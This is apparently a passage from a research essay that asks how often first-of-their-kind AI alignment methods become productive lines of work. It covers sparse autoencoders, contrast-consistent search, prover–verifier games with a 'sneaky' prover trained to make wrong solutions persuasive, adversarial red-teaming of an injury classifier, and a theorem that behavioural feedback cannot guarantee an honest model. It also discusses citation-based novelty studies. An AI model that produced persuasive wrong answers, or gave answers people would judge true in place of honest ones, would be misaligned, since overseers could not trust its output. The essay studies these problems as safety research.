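An early test would probably have given much the same result. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared the eight designs from 2023 and 2024, the newer ones did slightly better at probing, but the difference could have been due to chance. Researchers might therefore have learned most of what they learned in 2025 with a few weeks of work at the end of 2023. They would still have needed to collect the datasets and train autoencoders on a reasonably capable model, which was harder before Google DeepMind released its collection.

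It's less clear what people would have done with the result. Some would have blamed immature autoencoders and carried on, which would have been reasonable with a method only a few months old. Others might have left before anyone found that the method was useful for cleaning up data. The most likely benefit is that designers would have had a better target. The Matryoshka design, from December 2024, looks slightly worse than its rivals on the usual measures, but Karvonen and colleagues found it substantially better at keeping concepts separate. Researchers who judged designs by reconstruction alone could easily have passed it over. With a practical test from the start, more of the work in those 17 months might have gone into addressing faults like absorption, and fewer teams might have taken up an already crowded method.

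### Popular but unproven

Sparse autoencoders have been a great success at attracting attention, but they have not clearly become a productive line of work. The five-year period for the setting that Yun and colleagues opened up ended in March 2026. Several groups had reported gains by then, but comparisons with stronger baselines had removed or reduced many of them. One gain that may stand comes from a 2024 experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues used features to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a kind of search pattern used in programming. They beat their baselines when labelled data were scarce. Smith and colleagues consider such cases niche or contrived, and the two-group rule requires a second, unconnected team.

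Real use would be enough, even without such a contest. Cleaning a dataset counts as real use, but the clearest examples so far come from researchers who were cleaning data for experiments on autoencoders. If the deadline is counted from Cunningham and colleagues' paper instead, it falls in September 2028. The method's best chance is probably in auditing. If a developer relied on these features to find faults in a model before releasing it, that would settle the question.

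## Which first papers were refuted, dropped or revived years later?

At least a few researchers have worked more or less continuously on each of RLHF, debate and sparse autoencoders. Work on the five methods below was less steady. Critics disproved the reasoning behind one, a team stopped working on another after admitting that it had oversold the results, and a third has no clear ending. Work on the other two resumed after gaps of three and nine years.

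### Reading a model's beliefs without labels

A language model may represent a fact correctly and still write something false, for instance by imitating a common misconception. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) tried to read the fact from the model's activations rather than its output. The paper trained an ordinary linear probe without labels, relying on the rule that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

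Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), gives every question both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The probe assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training minimises

L = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. It equals 0.25 in that case, but only 0.01 for a confident 0.9 and 0.1.

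Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS did best in a test where the prompt began with several wrongly answered questions. One model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% accuracy, but CCS stayed above 82%. Most of the other models weren't misled by the wrong answers, so the evidence for this advantage comes from one model.

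Burns and colleagues called their work an initial step, but they made a bolder claim about why it worked, arguing that few features of a model other than truth would satisfy the same consistency rule.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that a probe can minimize the loss used in contrast-consistent search (CCS) by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "yes" version of a question and 0 for the "no" version when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Its loss would be zero, so the loss can't distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks whether the letter count is even.

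The proof shows that such probes are possible, but not that training finds them, so the team also ran experiments. In one, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling good reviews from bad ones fell to chance, and many of them detected the added word perfectly. In another, the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of whether the review was good or bad.

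CCS also gave similar answers to principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data vary most and makes no use of consistency. Scott Emmons had already calculated from the original results that this simpler method was 97% to 98% as effective. Burns and colleagues had noticed that it often worked, but took this as a sign that truth is a prominent feature in language models. Truth probably was prominent in the 2022 datasets. The critique therefore refutes the explanation but not the 71.2% result, so later work can still reasonably cite it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), for example, uses the result as evidence that models contain information about truth.

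Some researchers tried to repair or better understand CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adjusted the activations to make distractions like Alice less prominent, and *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) turned the search into a linear problem. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Wen, Ankner and colleagues including Burns, made a larger change. Its algorithm, internal coherence maximisation, has a model label a whole dataset so that each label is easy to predict from the others and no two labels contradict each other. The researchers then train the model on these labels.

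| Task | CCS | New algorithm | Training on supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting correct solutions to school mathematics problems | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Recognising common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (ordinary human labels) |

Wen and colleagues also used the algorithm to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. The assistant scored about as well overall as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and code. They say their work shows "for the first time" that unsupervised methods can match or exceed human supervision in realistic settings. That is a stronger priority claim than anything in the 2022 paper, though stronger results support it.

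In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested better baselines for those results in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. A simple procedure that feeds a model its own earlier answers as examples and removes contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the performance gap between giving the model no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. They also found that the consistency rule for the misconceptions task leaked information about the right answers, so the 90.9% may be too high. When they ran the published code on the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%.

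A month later, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made the tasks harder in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. In one test they borrowed the idea behind Alice, adding a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution to each mathematics problem, and most methods lost more than ten percentage points. In another, they asked whether political statements were true, and nearly all the methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. No method was reliable, and in real use the failures could easily go unnoticed, because people would use these methods when they had no correct answers to check against.

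Fabien Roger co-wrote the 2025 paper and both critical follow-ups, so some of the toughest testing came from inside the group. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, by a separate team of Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, applies the new algorithm to moral judgements.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep looking inside models. Friedl, Ward and colleagues proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that training with feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee an honest system, even if the feedback is always correct. The system may learn to give answers that people would judge true, which earns the same reward during training. The theorem doesn't cover methods that examine a model's activations.

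CCS hasn't become a productive line of work, though its five-year period doesn't end until December 2027. Its goal has fared much better than its method.

### Training against rare disasters

In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs that a model gets wrong, and the model then trains on them. Researchers had used it widely for image classifiers, and in one earlier project people attacked a detector of offensive speech. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) applied it to a setting where a single failure counts as a catastrophe. Daniel Ziegler, who had led the 2019 work on summaries at OpenAI, did this work with colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation.

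A language model continued short stories, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors wrote examples of injuries that the classifier would miss, at first by hand and later with a tool that suggested replacement words. The team then retrained the classifier on these examples.

| | Before adversarial training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
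| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Even after the time per failure doubled to 26 minutes, an attacker would still find about 18 failures in an eight-hour day. The low miss rate on ordinary stories came mainly from a very cautious threshold. The classifier blocked anything it rated as more than about 0.2% likely to contain an injury, so it also rejected a quarter of harmless continuations.

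The paper calls the work exploratory and lists drawing attention to the high-stakes setting as one of its contributions. Redwood's announcement on the AI Alignment Forum was more upbeat. One reader there asked whether the project had worked, since failures had become only twice as hard to find.

Later in 2022 the team published a reassessment, saying that their announcement had been too positive and that they regretted giving a misleading impression. They had hoped for a classifier that, as far as anyone could tell, never missed an injury, and had fallen far short. After the paper came out, one of them had spent about 40 minutes constructing a continuation in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%. The team also suspected that much of the measured improvement came from the classifier learning to recognise the style of the contractors'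 attacks.

They didn't think they had a proper negative result either. The model was small, they had updated it only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, and the contractors had mostly written examples with borderline injuries, so a better attempt might have succeeded. After months of work, it was still unclear whether adversarial training can make a model this reliable.

Ziegler and colleagues published the paper at NeurIPS that year. Redwood first moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, then largely dropped the programme, and is now better known for AI control. Other groups have continued with a variant of the method called latent adversarial training, in which the attacker changes a model's activations instead of its input.

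### Penalties for side effects

A robot that earns a reward for crossing a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Avoiding such side effects was one of the five problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, approached it with an idea from research on safe exploration, where a learning system avoids steps it can't undo. They subtract a penalty from the reward for completing the task:

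total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The deviation measures how far the robot has moved the world from some reference state. Older methods checked only whether the robot could still get back to that state. Once it has broken one vase it can't, so breaking a hundred more adds no penalty. Relative reachability measures the share of all possible states that the robot could have reached from the reference state but no longer can.

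Three vases, each whole or broken, have eight possible arrangements. Breaking one vase makes four of them unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking all three makes seven unreachable, for a penalty of 0.875. The penalty now grows with the damage, though the first vase adds more to it than the other two combined.

The choice of reference state matters just as much. If it is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent any change, even a customer eating sushi from a conveyor belt. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small grid world, the robot took the sushi off the belt. If the reference is a world in which the robot never acted, the robot may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and then put the vase back so that it breaks anyway. The solution was to compare the effects of each action with those of doing nothing for that one step, and to include delayed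 effects.

With this reference, relative reachability avoided all three faults in the grid worlds. So did attainable utility, a measure of how much an action changes the robot's ability to pursue a range of other goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues developed it, building on the first version of the 2018 paper. Krakovna and colleagues made modest claims, calling good behaviour in these worlds a "bare minimum" and their penalty an ingredient of a solution.

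Averaging over all states is very hard outside toy tasks, since 20 vases already have more than a million arrangements. Attainable utility is easier to scale because it needs only a sample of goals. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli used it with a single random goal in SafeLife, a collection of larger puzzle worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. But those worlds are still grids, and it's unclear how to apply the idea to a chatbot. Someone would have to decide what doing nothing means in a conversation, and which future possibilities an answer closes off.

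Two groups with no shared authors improved on simpler penalties within five years. Whether that makes side-effect penalties a productive line of work depends on whether the simpler penalties were strong baselines, which is doubtful in toy worlds. The work also has no obvious end date. A lack of recent papers under the same name wouldn't show that it had ended, because researchers may have carried the idea into work on cautious AI agents without using the old terms.

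### Learning what a person wants by playing a game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of Turner's co-authors on attainable utility, had earlier introduced cooperative inverse reinforcement learning with Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan in 2016. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers people's goals by watching them act, and usually assumes that they are just pursuing those goals. The 2016 paper put this method into a game in which a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to find out what the person values and the person has a reason to teach it.

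The paper illustrates this with paperclips, each worth θ to the person, and staples, each worth 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51. If the person makes two paperclips, worth 1.02, the robot concludes that it should make 90 more, worth 45.9, for a total of 46.9. If the person makes one of each, worth only 1.00, the robot infers that the two are about equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51.

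Making one of each is the better choice when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that took the person's actions at face value would not learn what the person was trying to teach it.

The paper was mainly theoretical, with experiments on a small simulated navigation task. The game is very hard to solve at a realistic size because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have and for how the person will react. Related work, including a 2017 analysis of when a robot would let a person switch it off, continued to use simple settings.

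*AssistanceZero* (2025) took on a much larger problem, in which an assistant helps a person build in a world like the video game Minecraft without knowing what the person wants to build. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, the number of ways to fill 400 positions with ten kinds of block. The system adapts AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, by adding a neural network that predicts the person's actions and the reward. It did better than standard reinforcement learning and imitation, and people who worked with it needed fewer actions to finish their buildings.

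*AssistanceZero* traces assistance games back to earlier work by Fern and colleagues, so the 2016 paper's claim to be first needs some qualification. The revival came about four years too late for the five-year test, and it wouldn't have counted as an independent success anyway, since Russell and Dragan worked on both papers. It did finally test the 2016 idea on a task too large to solve exactly, although building in Minecraft is still a toy task in one sense, because the goal is much clearer than in most requests for help.

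### Making answers easy to check

Work on prover–verifier games resumed sooner. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues adapted interactive proofs, a topic in complexity theory, to train neural networks. A powerful prover tries to persuade a weaker verifier of an answer, whether or not it is right, and the verifier tries to reach the correct answer. In tests on two small algorithmic tasks, the verifier learned to get reliable information from an untrusted prover.

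This is close to debate between AI systems, but the verifier also learns, and the provers don't have to argue with each other. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, applied the game to language models in 2024, using school mathematics problems. One model played both a helpful prover, rewarded most for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and a "sneaky" prover, rewarded most for wrong solutions that convinced it. The helpful prover's reward was higher for a correct but unconvincing solution than for a convincing wrong one.

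During training, the verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The guarantee the researchers were aiming for covers only sneaky provers from the same family of models, so a stronger model might still fool the verifier.

The method also reduced accuracy. A model trained only to be correct solved more problems than one whose solutions also had to be easy to check, a loss known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes splitting the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems, and the other rewrites its solutions in a form that is easy to check, without changing the answers. This should reduce the tax, because the solver no longer has to trade accuracy for clarity.

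By the end of the five-year window in August 2026, two groups unconnected to the original authors had taken up the game. That is more outside interest than most of these methods attracted, but it isn't a clear pass. The OpenAI version beat its baseline on checkability but lost to it on accuracy, so whether the game passes depends on how much accuracy a developer would give up for answers that people can check.

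### How lines of work end or resume

| Method | What stopped or slowed it | Public record | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search | Refutation of its rationale | Proofs, experiments and forum posts | Newer methods pursue the goal, none reliably |
| Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability | The team moved on | The team's own reassessment | Project over, variants continue elsewhere |
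| Side-effect penalties | No clear route to language models | No clear account of an ending | Uncertain |
| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | Realistic games were too hard to solve | Later work describes the obstacle | Resumed in a Minecraft-like world |
| Prover–verifier games | Early tests covered only toy tasks | Little explanation of the gap | Resumed with language models |

The refutation of CCS was the most useful ending for other researchers. It came within a year of the paper, showed exactly what was wrong, and provided a test that Canavan and colleagues could adapt more than two years later. Interest in the problem continued, and if anything the refutation gave people a clearer idea of what a better method had to do. Wen and colleagues designed their algorithm partly in response to it.

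Redwood's reassessment was less conclusive, but it identified shortcuts that other teams should avoid. Outsiders could hardly have written it, because they wouldn't have known what the team had hoped to achieve. But it appeared as a forum post, so people who find the conference paper through a citation may never see it.

Side-effect penalties are harder for a newcomer to assess. Someone who wants to try them on a language model today can't easily tell whether earlier teams tried and failed, saw a fatal problem in advance, or became interested in something else. An experiment could be worthwhile if nobody has tried, but it would probably waste a few months if three groups have already failed without publishing.

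The first papers on the two revived methods, assistance games and prover–verifier games, each described a game without tying it to a particular learning algorithm, so later researchers could keep the rules and use stronger players. Assistance games needed better planning, which AlphaZero supplied, and prover–verifier games needed models that could write out a solution in words. Both advances came from people working on other problems. The original researchers' persistence may have helped revive assistance games, but it can't explain OpenAI's interest in prover–verifier games, because none of Anil's team worked on the 2024 paper.

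Relative reachability is also a general definition, and no comparable advance has revived it so far. A general idea may still prove useful years later, but until then it is hard to tell from one that will never work.

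## How often do new combinations pay off?

Nobody seems to have measured how often first-of-their-kind combination papers in alignment lead to a productive line of work. Several very large studies of science as a whole, which used citations to measure success, found that papers with unusual combinations of sources are more likely than others to become highly cited. One of the studies found that such papers are also more likely to get hardly any citations.

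### Unusual pairs of journals

The best known is *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), which covers 17.9 million papers. The researchers used journals as rough stand-ins for areas of knowledge, and counted how often each pair of journals appeared together in papers' reference lists. Large journals often appear together by chance, so they also shuffled all the citations at random, keeping the number that each paper gave and received. They then gave every pair of journals a z-score:

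z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

If two journals appear together 130 times in a year, and the shuffled versions average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, the pair scores 3. A negative score means the pair appears less often than expected by chance. In 1980, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* scored 21.55 with *Experientia* and −17.67 with *Life Sciences*.

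Two numbers then describe each paper. The median score of its pairs shows how conventional the paper is overall. The 10th percentile shows how unusual its rarer pairs are, and if it is below zero, at least a tenth of the pairs are rarer than chance. Uzzi and colleagues called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited after eight years. For papers from 1990 to 2000, the hit rates were:

| | With unusual pairs | Without unusual pairs |
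|---|---|---|
| Conventional overall (top half) | 9.11% | 5.82% |
| Less conventional (bottom half) | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers were most likely to be hits when they combined a mostly familiar set of sources with a few unusual pairs. Only 6.7% of papers did this, and even among those, only about 9% were hits, compared with 5% of all papers. Unusual pairs in a less conventional paper raised the hit rate only slightly above 5%.

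First combination papers may have this mixture because they join a familiar method to a problem with its own literature. Most of their references would be ordinary for work on either the method or the problem, and the unusual pairs would come from citing the two together. Teams may find such links more easily, since one member can know the method and another the problem. Unusual pairs appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of single-author papers.

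The pattern also appears in other data. In *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025), Ke, Pan and Mao repeated the analysis on almost 38 million papers from a different database. For the 1990s, the best group had a hit rate of 7.85%, lower than the original 9.11% but still the highest of the four groups. That group's rate fell from 9.08% for papers from the 1960s to 7.37% for those from the 2000s.

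### Pairs that nobody had cited before

A rare pair of journals may have been cited together before. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) looked for pairs that no paper in their database had cited together since 1980. They searched the reference lists of 773,311 research articles published in 2001 and followed the articles' citations for 14 years.

Some new pairs are much less surprising than others. Two journals on neighbouring topics may never have appeared together but may often appear alongside the same third journal. Wang and colleagues therefore compared the company that the two journals keep, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with nothing in common. The novelty score of a paper is the sum over its new pairs:

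novelty = Σ (1 − cosine similarity)

Suppose earlier papers cited journal A alongside three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and journal B alongside the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. The similarity of A and B is (3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√34 × √49), or 0.81. A paper that cites A and B together for the first time gains 0.19 points. It would gain a full point if no journal had been cited with both A and B.

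The researchers illustrate the score with a paper that actually combined two existing instruments. In 2004, Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann put a microtome, a device for cutting very thin slices, inside the chamber of an electron microscope. The microscope scans the surface of a block of tissue, the microtome shaves off a slice, and the microscope scans the next layer. This automated collecting images sharp enough to trace connections between individual neurons, and has helped researchers trying to map the brain. The paper cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs, and nine of those pairs were new. It scored 8.99, among the top 1% in its field, but didn't become one of the 1% most cited papers in biology until 2012.

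Of the articles published in 2001, 89% had no new pairs, and most of the rest had just one. Wang and colleagues called a paper highly novel if its score was in the top 1% of its field. They compared these papers with those that had no new pairs, controlling for field, team size and the length of the reference list. Highly novel papers received 12% more citations on average, but their citation counts varied more. Their odds of being in the most cited tenth rather than the middle 80% were 17% higher, and so were their odds of being in the least cited tenth.

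Highly novel papers had 40% higher odds of being in the top 1%. The absolute increase is small, since if an ordinary paper has a 1% chance, a highly novel one has about 1.4%.

Highly novel papers were also slow to gain recognition. Over the first couple of years, they were less likely than ordinary papers to be among the most cited, and they became more likely only from the fourth year. Moderately novel papers, which had at least one new pair but a lower score, took nine years to reach that point. Much of the eventual success came from other fields, where highly novel papers had 62% higher odds of being top cited, but they had no clear advantage in their own field.

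If the same pattern holds in alignment, a five-year test will miss some papers that eventually do well. Alignment may differ, because its researchers read each other's preprints within days and the relevant technology changes quickly. But research on debate between AI systems took more than five years to do well, so a study of alignment papers should follow them for longer than that where possible.

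Wang and colleagues also tried to exclude trivial combinations from their novelty score by counting a new pair only if another paper reused it within three years. This leaves out new combinations that everybody ignored, which a base rate needs to include. They report that their findings hold without this condition, so it probably doesn't explain the main pattern.

### New results and borrowed tools

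*Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label each novelty claim in the introductions of 15,322 *Nature Communications* articles as a new theory, method or result. It found that 61% of the articles claimed only new results and 37% claimed all three. Claiming more kinds of novelty evidently doesn't guarantee more attention, since the articles claiming only new results received about 19% more citations over five years and had 43% higher odds of being among the top 1%.

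First combination papers are hard to classify because the model could label "we are the first to use active learning to detect deceptive answers" as a claim to a new method, a new result or both. Articles claiming both, but no new theory, had the highest estimated citations, but there were only 41 of them. The labels are also imperfect (the model reached an F1 score of 0.77 on 50 articles that people had labelled), and all the articles had passed review at a selective journal.

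*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) studied something closer to the use of a known method in a new setting. It compared about 698,000 papers that used AI with about 430,000 that didn't, from 2004 to 2024, and sorted the AI papers by how they used AI. "Tool" papers applied an existing model to a task, while "adaptation" papers modified a model to suit the task.

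Tool papers were 19.1 percentage points more likely than papers without AI to be in the top tenth of their field for unusual combinations of sources, and adaptation papers were 12.0 points more likely. Ding and colleagues also identified new concepts by looking for phrases that had never appeared in a title or abstract before and that another paper later reused. Adaptation papers were 10.2 points more likely than papers without AI to introduce a new concept, while tool papers were only 2.3 points more likely.

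Part of the tool papers' lead on unusual combinations is almost automatic, since a biologist who uses a neural network will usually cite both biology and computer science. That part isn't evidence of a good idea. The citation results are more informative. Adaptation papers had the largest advantage and were 11.6 percentage points more likely than papers without AI to be among the most cited tenth over ten years. Researchers who change a borrowed method to fit its new setting may get more from it than those who apply it unchanged, though the difference may instead arise because better-funded or more skilled teams are more likely to make such changes. RLHF is consistent with adaptation helping, since its summaries became good only after the researchers reworked how they collected people's choices.

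### Where the measures fail

Pairs of cited journals are a poor proxy for whether a paper applies a method in a new setting. Papers on active learning and papers on deceptive language models often appear at the same few machine learning conferences. If the hypothetical detector paper cites NeurIPS for its method and ICML for its problem, the pair will look very common, even if nobody has tried the combination before. Another paper may get a high novelty score because its introduction cites a philosophy journal in passing.

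The databases also leave out many places where alignment research appears. Ke and colleagues excluded conference papers, and Ding and colleagues excluded preprints. None of the studies covers forum posts.

Citations are also a poor proxy for success. The 2023 papers on sparse autoencoders were very highly cited long before anyone had compared the method broadly with ordinary probes. And because a hit is defined as a paper in the top 5%, the hit rate is always 5%, whether most of a field's methods work or almost none do. These studies can show that one group of papers does better than another, but they can't show how often new combinations succeed.

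In these studies, papers with unusual pairs had a hit rate of 9.11%, compared with 5.82% for conventional papers, and papers with new pairs had roughly a 1.4% chance of reaching the top 1%. If ordinary alignment papers seldom lead to a productive line of work, the studies give no reason to think that first combination papers are many times more likely to.

### Has anyone counted alignment agendas?

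Counting how many research agendas survive should be easier than counting how many succeed, and the yearly *Shallow review* lists look like a good place to start. Three editions have come out since 2023, but none gives a survival rate.

The closest evidence on this question is a remark in the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023). Its main author, who signs as Gavin, recalls that the live agendas had "changed completely" in five years, unless one counts very vague goals, and guesses that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around in 2028. That would be a very low survival rate, but it is one person's impression, not a count. Gavin also complains that alignment researchers have no common knowledge of what people have abandoned or renamed, or why.

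The review's "Graveyard" of inactive agendas shows how much trouble renaming causes. About half of the entries point to a successor or a new name. Debate is listed there with a note that it is now called "Critiques and ERO". *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists debate as active again, with six pieces of work from that year. Someone comparing the lists could easily conclude that debate ended in 2023 and started in 2025, although researchers had been working on it the whole time. Side-effect penalties are in the graveyard too, with an arrow to "power aversion", whose entry describes the state of that research as unknown.

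Reviews can also omit active agendas by accident. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* started from the previous year's list and set aside agendas with no public output. One researcher commented that it had left out an agenda from the 2023 list although the work was continuing, and an editor put it back. In another comment thread, about OpenAI's project to automate alignment research, a contributor to the review argued that others in the community were still pursuing the agenda, even though OpenAI had dissolved the team. Anyone counting surviving agendas would first have to decide whether to include those that have lost their original team but are still being pursued by others.

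Both the field and the lists have changed. The lists grew from about 200 links in the 2023 edition to about 300 in 2024 and about 800 in 2025. The editors say that the field grew and that they looked harder. They also changed their categories for 2025, splitting and merging many of the roughly 70 agendas. *Methodology*, a page on the review's website, describes the new scheme as specific to that year and warns that a missing paper or researcher isn't strong evidence of irrelevance.

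Even an accurate survival rate would measure whether people kept working on an agenda, not whether it succeeded. The 2023 edition included an agenda if the editors had heard of it and at least one person had recently been working on it. By that standard, an agenda could survive for decades with one researcher, even if its methods never beat a baseline.

Another inventory, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), sets out what researchers should work on next. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) describes who was working on what at the time and links to older overviews, including a yearly literature review by Larks. These older lists could be useful for finding out what people were trying before the outcomes were clear.

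### Why remembered cases mislead

Without a count, people have to judge the success rate from the papers they remember. Suppose that 10 of 100 first papers succeed, and that people remember 40% of the successes and 2% of the failures. On average, they will remember 4 successes and 1.8 failures, so successes will make up about 69% of the papers they remember, although the true rate is 10%.

More generally, if the base rate is b and people are k times as likely to remember a success, then

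share of successes among remembered papers = kb / (kb + 1 − b)

The same 69% could come from very different base rates:

| How much likelier people are to remember a success | Base rate that gives 69% |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 69% |
| 5 times | 31% |
| 20 times | 10% |
| 50 times | 4% |

Nobody knows the right row for alignment, so even a perfect list of well-known first papers wouldn't reveal the base rate.

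Asking experts to name failures as well wouldn't solve the problem, because they would think of the interesting ones. Contrast-consistent search is memorable partly because another team proved that its rationale was wrong. A typical failure is probably much duller. Somebody tries a method on a new problem, reports a small gain, and moves on, and nobody finds out whether the gain was real.

The methods whose histories are easiest to tell have the same bias. Here are nine of them, sorted by whether they became a productive line of work within five years:

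| Outcome | Methods and settings |
|---|---|
| Passed | RLHF for language models (2019) |
| Didn't pass in time, but had better results later | Debate (2018), assistance games (2016) |
| Time has run out, but the verdict is doubtful or disputed | RLHF for games and simulated robots (2017), side-effect penalties (2018), prover–verifier games (2021) |
| Depends on the starting date | Sparse autoencoders (not clearly a pass from 2021, still open from 2023) |
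| Not passed, but still has time | Contrast-consistent search (2022), adversarial training for high-stakes reliability (2022) |

The table has one clear success in nine cases, but that 11% is not a meaningful success rate because the table includes only methods that attracted enough follow-up work, criticism or regret to leave a record. It omits papers that nobody followed up, which makes the success rate look too high. It also omits methods that worked at once and became so ordinary that nobody remembers who first tried them, which makes the rate look too low. The table cannot show which omission matters more.

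### A study that would give an answer

A cohort study would avoid this problem. Researchers would choose papers by date and content, without looking at what happened next, and then find out what became of every one.

A study of how often new combinations succeed would need a sampling frame, which is the full list of papers it could draw from. This list should come from records made at the time, such as preprint listings, forum archives, and conference and workshop programmes. For a study starting now, 2018 to 2021 would be a sensible period, since almost all of those papers are at least five years old. Lists of influential papers and recent surveys would be useless for this purpose because they were compiled with knowledge of which ideas did well.

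The 2025 *Shallow review* shows that a broad search is possible. Its editors collected about 3,300 candidate links and published them along with their code. They searched for phrases such as "AI safety" and also gathered all the papers of about 120 safety researchers. The second method would be wrong for a cohort study. Researchers who are well known today may be on such a list partly because their early papers succeeded, while someone who published one failed experiment in 2019 and left the field wouldn't be. Every item also needs checking by hand. A reader pointed out that one entry in the review listed three papers under titles that don't exist, although the links led to real work.

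The researchers would screen papers from the full list in random order until they had found, say, 40 first combination papers. If one paper in ten qualifies, they would have to screen about 400. A language model could screen the papers first, as in the study of *Nature Communications*, but people should check the papers it rejects as well as those it selects. Otherwise, the sample may contain only the papers with the most prominent claims of novelty.

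The coding rule could consist of three questions:

1. Is it a first combination paper?
2. Is its result weak, and if so, in which way?
3. Did the method become a productive line of work in that setting within five years?

Coders should answer the first two questions from the paper alone, without seeing its citation count. They should also write down the setting in a short phrase before anyone looks for later work. If they wait, they can turn a failure into a success by describing the setting more broadly. For example, the setting of the 2017 paper on human preferences could be described as "Atari games and simulated robots" or as "tasks whose goals are hard to specify". RLHF clearly succeeded in the broader setting, but it is uncertain whether it succeeded in the narrower one.

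Other people should then answer the third question. They can start with papers that cite the original, but should also search for descriptions of the method, in case its name has changed. Where the record allows, they should also note the outcome after ten years. Some papers will have no clear outcome, and the study should report how the result changes if all of those count as successes or all as failures.

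At least two coders should judge every paper independently, because the hard cases matter a great deal when successes are rare. Suppose each of them finds 6 successes among 40 papers and they agree on 36 papers. That is 90% agreement, which sounds excellent. But if they made their choices at random, each picking 15% of the papers, they would still agree 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

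κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) ≈ 0.61

In this example, the coders agree on only four successes, and each counts two more that the other rejects. The success rate could be from 10% to 20%, depending on who is right, so they would need to discuss the four disputed papers or ask a third person.

Suppose they settle on 6 successes in 40, or 15%. A common formula for the 95% interval, due to Edwin Wilson, is

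(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15, n = 40 and z = 1.96, it gives a range of about 7% to 29%. That range is wide, but it would still be evidence against the view that half of all first papers succeed, and against the view that only one in fifty does. If the coders found no successes, the base rate could still be as high as about 9%.

A larger sample would narrow the range, though slowly:

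| Successes | Papers | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 15% | 7% to 29% |
| 24 | 160 | 15% | 10% to 21% |
| 60 | 400 | 15% | 12% to 19% |

To tell whether first combination papers do better or worse than other work, the researchers would also need a comparison group from the same years, such as papers that improve on an already tried combination. The difference between groups is harder to measure. With 40 papers in each group and success rates near 15%, its standard error is about 8 percentage points, so only a gap of roughly 16 points or more could be distinguished from chance.

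A sample of papers can't include experiments that nobody wrote up, so the study would give the success rate of published attempts only. The rate for all attempts is probably lower. Fellowship programmes could help estimate it by keeping lists of every project their fellows start, including those that don't lead to a paper.
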